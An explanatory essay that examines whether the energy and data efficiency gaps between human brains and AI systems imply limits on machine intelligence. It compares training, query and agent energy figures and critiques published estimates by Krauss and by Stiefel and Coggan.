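# Do Efficiency Gaps Between Brains and AI Predict Limits on What AI Can Do?

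## The inference and the terms it uses

The human brain supports perception, memory, learning and thought on about 20 watts, as Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate used in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025).

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems use far more power and learn from far more words than a human brain does. They run on computers that draw megawatts, and developers train many of them on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, the range given in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). Several writers have inferred from this gap that machine intelligence must meet a limit. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from electricity use that thinking computers would not rival people in the near term. Klaus Stiefel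 and Jay Coggan argued, also from electricity use, that present computer architectures are very unlikely to yield a superintelligence, meaning a system significantly more intelligent than people. Other researchers take the same gap as proof that AI has a great deal of room to improve. At least four separate arguments start from this gap, and each needs different evidence.

### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and joules

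Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units, usually in layers, that together carry out complex computations. A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm sets these parameters by repeatedly passing examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces it. Running the network means applying the trained parameters to new material, as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers also call this stage "inference", the term used in the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress. "Running" is clearer here because this debate is also about what one can infer from an efficiency gap.

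The networks behind chatbots are language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token can be a whole word or part of one. The USCC glossary, for example, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 200 million tokens are about 150 million words. A language model can also learn a new task while it runs, from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

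Computation is usually measured in FLOP. Our World in Data (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store decimals. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

Power is the rate at which a system uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours, in an hour. Comparing watts alone can mislead, because two systems may take very different amounts of time to do the same job. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) describe a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons of mouse cortex that drew 270 kilowatts. It took more than eight hours and about 7.8 billion joules to reproduce one second of activity.

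Many of these comparisons span orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000.

### What an efficiency gap is

An efficiency gap is a ratio:

*gap = (energy or data an AI system uses to reach performance P on task T) ÷ (energy or data a person uses to reach P on T)*

Energy efficiency is how much of a task a system completes per joule. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given performance. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, so the energy gap and the data gap must be measured separately.

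The efficiency ratio between a brain and a computer can only be calculated for a task they both do. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* compares the brain's 20 watts with the power draw of the world's largest supercomputer, which is over a million times higher. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't give an efficiency gap because the two are doing different jobs. On some tasks, the computer is more efficient. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University points out in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. If a 150-watt processor takes a hundred microseconds, it uses 0.015 joules, while the brain uses 72,000 joules, nearly five million times as much.

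Comparing efficiency also requires equal performance on both sides. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that learning efficiency cannot be meaningfully compared between systems that end at vastly different levels of skill. Raw word counts do not account for this difference. Warstadt and colleagues report that language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children and still do worse than people on many language tests, so the word ratio understates the gap on those tests. But a large model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its trillions of words, and no child learns all that from their first hundred million. For that wider body of knowledge, the same ratio may overstate the gap.

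A comparison's boundary is the list of what each side's total includes. The BabyLM estimate includes all speech around a child, including speech the child overhears. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, but tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sights and other sensations count as data. People also start with priors, which are what a learner assumes or knows before it meets a task, and evolution supplied some of them. Chollet recommends comparing only systems whose priors are sufficiently alike.

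For energy, the main boundary question is whether to count training. One run of training serves every later use of the model, and amortisation spreads its cost over all of them:

*energy per use = (training energy ÷ number of uses) + running energy per use*

If training took 10 million kilowatt-hours and the model then answered a billion questions, training would add 10 watt-hours to each answer. If the model answered only a thousand questions, training would add 10,000 kilowatt-hours to each. Both figures are correct, so a writer who leaves out the number of uses can arrive at almost any efficiency gap between brains and AI.

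Running energy equals the FLOP a task requires divided by the FLOP a machine performs per joule. The Frontier supercomputer draws 21 megawatts and performs about 80 billion FLOP per joule, a number that better chips raise. Algorithmic progress lowers the FLOP a task requires. The term means a reduction, through better methods, in the computation or data needed for a fixed level of performance.

### Four meanings of "limit"

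Writers who say that AI faces a limit may mean that physics forbids the performance in question. The standard example of a physical bound on computing is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg adds that reversible computing could in principle avoid the bound because it doesn't erase information. Brains obey the same physics as chips, so physics allows human performance on 20 watts.

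A weaker claim is that the performance is impossible within a given supply of power. Stiefel and Coggan calculate that a superintelligence would need far more power than the generating capacity of the United States, which is about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. They say explicitly that they do not think such a system is impossible in principle.

Others mean that current methods cannot get there, however many resources they are given. For example, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that truly human-like machines will have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time in both what they learn and how they learn it. New methods would lift this kind of limit, but more electricity would not.

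Finally, "limit" can mean delay. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, 10¹² times what the brain uses. Closing that gap would take about 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at his rate of three years per doubling. Apart from logistics, he saw "no other impediment in principle".

One of these claims can become another over time. A supply shortage becomes a delay if engineers can build more power stations or better chips. A capability ceiling, in the strict sense, is a level of performance that a specified kind of system cannot exceed within a specified budget. Evidence can test a claim about a ceiling only if the claim specifies both the system and the budget.

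### Four arguments from the same gap

The budget argument multiplies. It comes in an energy version and a data version.

1. An AI system needs *G* times the energy or data that people need for a task.
2. People would need an amount *H* for that task.
3. *G* × *H* is more than the world, or the developer, can supply.
4. Therefore the task is out of the system's reach within that supply.

Stiefel and Coggan write the energy version as an equation. They multiply the power of one brain by the efficiency gap, by the number of brains whose joint intelligence the machine must match, and by the margin by which it must exceed them. The data version relies on the limited supply of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the first and largest stage of training, on general text, will at some point run out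 of data.

The missing-mechanism argument treats the gap as a symptom.

1. AI systems use more energy or data than people because they lack some property *X* of human minds or brains.
2. Higher capability requires *X*.
3. Developers will not obtain *X* by enlarging present systems.
4. Therefore present kinds of AI will stop short of that capability.

Sutskever states the first premise in its usual modern form when he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For Lake and colleagues, *X* includes models of cause and effect and an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. But they confine their case to machines meant to think like humans, and say that it has little bearing on other AI. Anyone claiming a limit on AI capability in general has to argue for the second premise separately. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that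 many writers skip this argument and only name a property that matters to the brain and observe that nobody can build it.

The definitional argument concerns what the word "intelligence" means.

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into new skills.
2. AI systems need more experience than people to gain the same skills from comparable priors.
3. Therefore AI systems are less intelligent than people, however skilled they become.

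The first premise is close to Chollet's definition, which he offers as a useful tool, not as the one true account. Schematically, the definition is skill and breadth of generalisation divided by priors plus experience. It leaves out energy, although Chollet lists energy efficiency as a possible addition, so the argument as it stands draws only on the data gap.

The headroom argument points the other way.

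1. The brain reaches human performance with little energy and little data.
2. Nothing in physics reserves that efficiency for living tissue.
3. Therefore AI systems could become far more efficient than they are.

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) take this approach, searching biology for principles that engineers could borrow. Sutskever combines this argument with the missing-mechanism argument. He thinks present models lack something fundamental, and he also calls human learning "a proof that it can be done". These claims are consistent because the first is about today's methods and the second is about possible ones.

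The three arguments for a limit can fail separately. If electricity became almost free, the budget argument would fail, but a system that lacked an essential mechanism would still fall short however much power it had. Suppose instead that nothing essential is missing and size alone is enough. Kokotajlo compares this to the aeroplane, which flies well without a bird's energy efficiency. The missing-mechanism argument would then be wrong, but there might still be too little power to run a system of the necessary size. The definitional argument can hold even if the other two fail, because Chollet distinguishes intelligence from "potential", the highest skill a system can reach, and grants that unlimited training data can raise skill. A system might therefore count as less intelligent than a person and still beat people at every task anyone sets it. A critic who rejects his definition in favour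 of an older one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, must still ask whether there is enough electricity.

### A system that needs 1,000 times the energy

Suppose a person spends an hour on a task, and their brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in that time. An AI system does the task equally well, also in an hour, but uses 1,000 times as much energy. That is 20 kilowatt-hours, or a steady draw of 20 kilowatts. All the figures are invented and leave out the price of the chips.

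At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $2. If an hour of the person's work costs $50, the power bill is not a reason to reject the system. The efficiency gap is real, but it does not affect what the system can do.

Scarce power reduces how much work gets done in a given time. A site with a 5-kilowatt generator and a battery could finish the task in four hours instead of one. A one-gigawatt power station could run 50,000 copies at human speed, enough to do about 440 million hours of human work in a year. The station couldn't power a larger project in that year, and this is the soundest form of the budget argument. But no single task of ordinary length comes near that limit, however clever a person would have to be to do it.

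So far the gap has stayed at 1,000. Suppose instead that the system needs disproportionately more energy for harder tasks. In the table, each step up in difficulty doubles the person's time. The gap stays constant in the third column, while the system's energy use rises tenfold per step in the last.

| Steps up in difficulty | Person's time (hours) | System's energy, constant gap (kWh) | System's energy, tenfold per step (kWh) |
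|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,280 | 20 million |
| 9 | 512 | 10,240 | 20 billion |

The ninth step takes the person about three months of full-time work. If the gap stays constant, the system's electricity for that step costs around a thousand dollars. If the system's energy use grows faster than the person's, the step takes more electricity than two one-gigawatt power stations produce in a year, and the gap has grown from 1,000 to about two billion. This second case has a true ceiling, because one station running for a year can power the system through the eighth step but not the ninth. Making the system ten times more efficient would raise that ceiling by only one step.

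Both columns start from the same measured gap of 1,000, so we can't use that measurement to distinguish them. They differ in how fast the system's resource use grows as tasks get harder. For language models, this growth is partly described by scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. But these formulas predict error on text, not how that error translates into success at harder tasks.

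## How much energy brains and AI systems use

AI systems can use several trillion times as much energy as brains or only a small fraction as much, depending on what one compares.

Nearly every comparison estimates human energy use from the brain's 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Much of that power keeps the brain ready to work. Neurons use energy to pump charged atoms across their membranes so that they can fire, and signalling at synapses, the junctions between neurons, is one of their largest uses of energy, according to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. Consumption rises somewhat during complex thought, but a resting brain still draws most of its 20 watts. Multiplying 20 watts by the time a person spends on a task therefore overstates the extra energy that the thinking uses.

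### Computation per joule

One way to compare the hardware is by how much computation it does per joule. Chip makers publish this figure, but there is no published equivalent for brains because neurons don't perform floating-point operations (FLOP). Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

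The method he trusts most counts signals between cells. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he takes each neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so:

*signals reaching synapses = (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 firings per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second*

A simple model of what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Modelling whether a neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for all 10¹¹ neurons. He expects learning to fit within the same range. He thinks the brain's other signalling mechanisms should add little because they are slower, rarer, less precise or less clearly relevant to the task.

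Carlsmith's other methods give a wider range of estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for a whole brain. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use far more computation and scale up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. One very detailed network model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹. Less computation might be enough, because neurons are noisy and redundant, so a program may not need to model each one, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller numbers stronger than those for larger ones, though he says the science is very far from settled.

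Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that developers have used to train many leading models, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and draws up to 700 watts. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 has enough raw computation to match it, but uses 35 times the brain's 20 watts. If the brain's figure is 10¹³, matching it takes a hundredth of the chip's capacity, or 7 watts. If it is 10¹⁷, matching it takes 100 chips and 70 kilowatts, which is 3,500 times the brain's power.

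Data centres perform fewer operations per joule than chip ratings imply. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, about a third of the H100's rated figure, and using it instead roughly triples each of the ratios above. Newer chips lower the ratios because they use less energy per operation. The B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter as much as the H100.

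All of these ratios describe a machine that could run a program as capable as a brain, if someone wrote one. Carlsmith's number is also an estimate of how much computing power should be enough, and he compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Training a model and raising a person

Twenty watts over 20 years comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, whose energy estimate multiplies five numbers:

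*246 million chip-hours × 0.7 kilowatts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kilowatt-hours*

The factor of 2.03 accounts for hardware other than the H100s, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 for chips drawing, on average, about three quarters of their peak power during training. The result is about 90,000 times the energy a brain uses in 20 years. The chip-hours are the least certain term because they rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

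Some more recent models have needed less. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though its largest models may have used more. At Grok 4's efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 62 gigawatt-hours, some 18,000 times the brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that developers use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. At the three companies Ostrovsky gives figures for, final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing. If xAI's share was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours, and the ratio exceeds 350,000.

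None of these is an efficiency gap in the strict sense, because a 20-year-old and a language model can do very different things.

### Answering a question

Running a trained model takes far less energy. Google calculated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, a figure that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather cites in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. That is 864 joules, which the brain uses in 43 seconds. Independent estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models in efficient data centres, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. According to the same study, several widely quoted figures are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions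 unlike those of a large commercial service.

Gemini's median prompt uses about as much energy as a brain does in 43 seconds, so which uses less depends on how long a person would take to produce the same answer. Someone who knows the capital of Peru can name it in five seconds, and the median prompt uses about nine times as much energy as their brain does in that time. If a person would need ten minutes to write a one-page summary, their brain would use 3.3 watt-hours, about 14 times as much as the median prompt.

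Google also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. The median prompt had therefore used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier, as much energy as a brain uses in 24 minutes. The fall came from better models, software and hardware. But the median depends on what people asked and which model replied, so it does not track the energy needed for a fixed task at fixed quality. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports a similar trend, with energy per AI task falling at least tenfold a year.

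People have begun to give AI much longer tasks. An AI agent plans its own steps, uses software tools, reads the results and tries again, often calling the underlying model dozens of times for one request. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* collects estimates of several to tens of watt-hours per task, while the IEA says such tasks use hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

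Hausfather measured his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over eight weeks in mid-2026. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier material that the agent was reading again. Anthropic does not publish its energy use per token, so he converted his token counts to energy using three published methods. His central estimate was 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, which is 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt and as much as a brain uses in seven and a half hours.

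An agent that finishes a day's work from one prompt uses about as much energy as a person's brain would use doing that work. If the agent saves only an hour of work, it uses seven or eight times as much energy as the brain would in that hour. Hausfather's 170 kilowatt-hours would power the brains of about 27 people working full-time for the same eight weeks. He didn't record how long people would have taken to do the same work, so we can't tell from his data whether the agents or people's brains were more efficient.

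### Copying neurons one by one

The largest gaps come from simulations that reproduce the brain's cells in detail. Stiefel and Coggan's mouse-cortex example used 7.8 billion joules per simulated second. At the human brain's average power per neuron, 10 million living neurons would use about 0.002 joules in one second, so the simulation used around four trillion times as much.

A person imitating a computer also uses far more energy than the computer does. Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper might take a person a minute, during which the brain uses 1,200 joules. An H100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule for the same multiplication, so the person uses over 10¹⁵ times as much. This gap doesn't show that people are poor thinkers. Chatbots produce text without simulating ion channels, just as people write without doing floating-point arithmetic, so the four-trillion ratio applies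 only to projects that try to copy cells.

### Bodies, upbringing, ancestors and users

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised most of the boundary questions in one answer on 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi alongside the India AI Impact Summit. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that his interviewer had mentioned a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He mentioned 20 years of food and the 100 billion people who had lived before and learned to escape predators and do science. He said the fair test compares the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

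For short questions, the numbers support him. His figure for an average ChatGPT query, 0.34 watt-hours, is about what a brain uses in a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that. But he published the figure in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, and it doesn't cover agents.

His point about upbringing is weaker. Growing up does take energy, but a brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and Grok 4's final training run used 90,000 times as much. Counting the whole body lowers the ratio only to 18,000, since a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day is about 100 watts, or 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. There is a fair case for including the body, since a brain needs a heart and lungs much as chips need cooling, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes only about 40% of an AI data centre's power to the main processors. The case against is that the body also uses energy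 to walk, digest and keep warm, which a chatbot doesn't have to do.

A wider boundary counts all the energy that a person's way of life uses. The United States uses 94 × 10¹⁵ British thermal units of energy a year for 340 million people, or about 9,200 watts each. At that rate, an American uses 1.6 gigawatt-hours in 20 years, and training Grok 4 took as much energy as raising about 190 Americans to that age. Comparisons that strongly favour AI tend to need a boundary this wide. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI systems emitted up to 1,500 times less carbon per page of text than human writers. If a page takes one Gemini prompt and emissions are proportional to energy use, the 1,500-fold ratio implies that a human writer uses 360 watt-hours per page, as much as a brain uses in 18 hours.

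Altman's reply also counts the energy used over human evolution. If the 100 billion people lived 30 years each on average, their brains used about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilowatt-hours, more than a million times what Grok 4's training took. Divided among the some 8 billion people now alive, that is about 66 megawatt-hours per person. Even after adding the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses while growing up, Grok 4's training used roughly 4,500 times as much energy as one person's total. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so a consistent comparison would count the energy used over human evolution on both sides.

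Spreading training energy over many uses helps AI's side of the comparison more than any of this, because a company can run any number of copies of a trained model, while an upbringing equips only one person. The 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses during upbringing come to 88 kilowatt-hours per working year over a 40-year career. A model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train and stayed in service for one year would match that rate if it did the work of 3.5 million people. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a billion people each sent such a model ten prompts a week for a year, training would add 0.6 watt-hours to each prompt, which is less than the brain uses in two minutes. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

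TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient because humans take '20 years'* accuses Altman of counting a person's lifetime energy use and "training" but not the model's. The test he called fair avoids that serious error by leaving out training on both sides. Only his appeal to food and ancestors invites the criticism. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, raised a moral objection that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

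### Proposals for a standard measure

Some researchers have tried to settle such disputes with a common unit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides the power a system uses by its intelligence, measured in practice as a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks. The result depends heavily on the tasks and weights chosen. It would favour the chip if sorting and arithmetic had heavy weights, and the brain if tasks that machines still fail did.

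*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes separate measures of energy efficiency for learning and control. The learning measure is how many bits of information a system gains about the structure of a specified environment per joule. The control measure is how many bits of influence its actions have over what its sensors later detect, per joule. For both, researchers must declare an accounting boundary, which specifies the energy use they count. The boundary matters because, as the paper proves, a system given blank memory from outside can in principle store information using almost no energy if the energy used to blank the memory is left out. Leaving out the energy used to train a model or raise a person would similarly make either look more efficient. Takahashi and Hayashi say that their numbers hold only relative to a benchmark, so the measures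 do not give a universal ratio between brains and machines.

In the table, a gap below 1 means the AI system or chip uses less energy than the person. The times for human work are assumptions, and the chip rows use the H100's rated speed.

| Comparison | AI system or chip | Person | Energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of 10 million neurons, one second | 7.8 billion J | 0.002 J | 4 trillion |
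| Grok 4's final training run; brain for 20 years | 310 GWh | 3.5 MWh | 90,000 |
| Grok 4's final training run; whole body for 20 years | 310 GWh | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP; brain for 20 years | 62 GWh | 3.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| Hardware, if the brain's work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 70 kW | 20 W | 3,500 |
| Grok 4's final training run; all energy used by one American in 20 years | 310 GWh | 1.6 GWh | 190 |
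| Hardware, if the brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 700 W | 20 W | 35 |
| Median Gemini prompt; five seconds of thought | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 Wh | 9 |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt; one hour of thought | 150 Wh | 20 Wh | 7.5 |
| Hardware, if the brain's work takes 10¹³ FLOP per second | 7 W | 20 W | 0.35 |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt; a 40-hour week of thought | 150 Wh | 800 Wh | 0.19 |
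| Median Gemini prompt; ten minutes of thought | 0.24 Wh | 3.3 Wh | 0.07 |
| One three-digit multiplication | 7 × 10⁻¹³ J | 1,200 J | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

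## The argument that energy use caps machine intelligence

The energy version of the budget argument depends mostly on the size of the efficiency gap. Estimates of the brain's power range only from about 10 to 20 watts, and generating capacity is known from records, but estimates of the gap in published versions of the argument range from 10⁵ to more than 10¹³.

### Krauss's 120 years

Krauss got his figure of 120 years by comparing a 10-trillion-watt computer with a 10-watt brain and assuming that efficiency doubles every three years. He did not say how much computation he assumed the brain performs, so Sandberg estimated it from the computer's power use. The average computer then in use spent about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 trillion watts supports 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

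Few estimates of the brain's processing rate are as high as 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Sandberg cites a collection of estimates with a median of 10¹⁸. At the higher rate, a 10-watt brain would use 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, about eight times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit, and an ordinary floating-point operation erases many bits. Sandberg also points out that graphics chips of the time could transcribe speech fairly well on about a hundred watts. By Krauss's estimate, such a chip had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity, but speech surely takes up a larger share of the brain than that.

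The figure of 25 billionths of a joule is an average over all the world's computers, many of them old. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics chip of the time, used 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP. On those chips, 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would have taken 16 billion watts, about 600 times less than Krauss said, without any new technology. Sandberg also disputes the three-year doubling time. The published trend was a doubling every 1.57 years, which shortens the 120 years to 63.

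More recent chips need less power. Performing 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 280 megawatts at the H100's rated speed, or about 890 megawatts at the lower efficiency that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4's training. One large power station could supply either amount, whereas Krauss expected to need roughly half of all the power humanity used. By Carlsmith's lower estimate of the computation required, a single H100 has enough raw speed.

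The 120 years is also the wrong waiting time, because it is when Krauss expected a computer to draw as little power as a brain. An owner who can pay for 280 megawatts doesn't need to wait for a machine that runs on 10 watts.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan write the power that a superintelligence would need as:

*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

They put *E*(brain) at 12 watts. *f* is the efficiency gap, here for the same amount of computation, *G* is the number of people to match, and *s* is the margin of superiority. They set *s* at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and writers often say that a superintelligence would be to people what people are to apes.

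They get *f* from a simulation of mouse cortex by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts.
2. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 megawatts.
3. A human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse's, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
4. Dividing by 12 watts gives a ratio that they print as 9 × 10⁸.
5. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply by 30,000 and reach *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³.

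Step 4 contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, which lowers *f* to about 6.5 × 10¹². The lower number is consistent with the paper's own energy figures of 7.7 × 10¹³ joules for one second of simulated human thought and 12 joules for the same second in a real brain.

The correction divides the results by four, too little to change the conclusion. With the printed *f*, a machine three times as intelligent as one person needs 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine three times as intelligent as all 8 billion people needs 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about a fiftieth of the Sun's output.

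A bigger problem is that the Blue Brain software simulated brain cells, which AI does not do, even though Stiefel and Coggan describe *f* as a comparison between brains and chips "running AI algorithms". Simulating a whole human brain this way in real time would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second, far more than even the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed. The hardware was also inefficient, performing about 5 billion FLOP per joule by its rated figures, a sixteenth of what Frontier does.

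Researchers who compare brains with AI chips find a far smaller *f*. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware. *More than MACs* (2025) uses average firing rates, synapse counts and metabolic energy to estimate that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in its survey fall below that range, but the H100, at its rated speed, performs only about 2.5 to 25 times fewer operations per joule than the brain. The paper forecasts that the gap could close within a decade, though it warns that counting operations leaves out the large amount of energy that computer memory uses and the limited ability of AI systems to learn.

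The table repeats the calculation with *f* at 10 and at 100, keeping 12 watts and *s* = 3.

| Value of *f* | Power to beat one person | Power to beat 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ (as printed) | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| 6.5 × 10¹² (corrected) | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| 100 | 3,600 W | 2.9 × 10¹³ W |
| 10 | 360 W | 2.9 × 10¹² W |

At *f* = 100, beating one person takes about as much power as an electric oven. Beating all of humanity still takes 24 times US capacity, or 2.4 times at *f* = 10. These smaller values of *f* come from comparing hardware operation by operation. The oven figure therefore holds only if software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, and nobody knows how to write a program that is sure to do so.

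### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection that AI need not copy brain cells. They accept that a machine could work quite differently from a brain, but say it must still perform the same amount of computation. The rest of their argument depends on this premise, because without it a cell-by-cell simulation has no bearing on how much energy AI needs.

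They support it with an analogy. A car is nothing like an ox, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work either way, because physics defines work by force and distance. The nearest equivalent for thinking is Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit of information, and it is far too low to support their argument. Sandberg takes a simple model in which a neuron loses about one bit each time it fires. If 10¹¹ neurons fire once a second, the minimum power needed to erase that many bits is less than a billionth of a watt. The brain uses about 11 orders of magnitude more. Takahashi and Hayashi likewise treat such limits as benchmarks far beyond current hardware. If thinking requires some minimum energy, as pulling a cart does, nothing suggests that it is anywhere near 12 watts.

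Evidence also suggests that less computation can be enough. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron tracks the currents through its membrane and takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model takes 13, about two orders of magnitude fewer, and Sandberg suggests that it may still produce the right behaviour. He expects special-purpose chips to save another one or two orders of magnitude. His main point, though, is that the computation a task needs depends on the level at which a system does it. A person sorts a list through slow, conscious steps, each involving huge numbers of neural firings, while a computer works directly on a compact representation of the list. If reasoning or planning also has a compact form, a machine could skip most of what neurons do.

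Stiefel and Coggan reply that simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", because real ones transform their inputs in complex ways. They concede that a machine which reproduced the brain's function without its biological detail might be 1,000 times more efficient than the simulation. They say this would not solve the problem, but by their own numbers it would, at least for one brain. Dividing 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts by 1,000 gives 9.7 × 10¹¹, which is below the 1.2 × 10¹² watts of US capacity. With the arithmetic corrected, the machine would need only a fifth of that capacity. Running one brain this way would be ruinously expensive, but the result contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the power requirement orders of magnitude above what a large industrial nation can generate.

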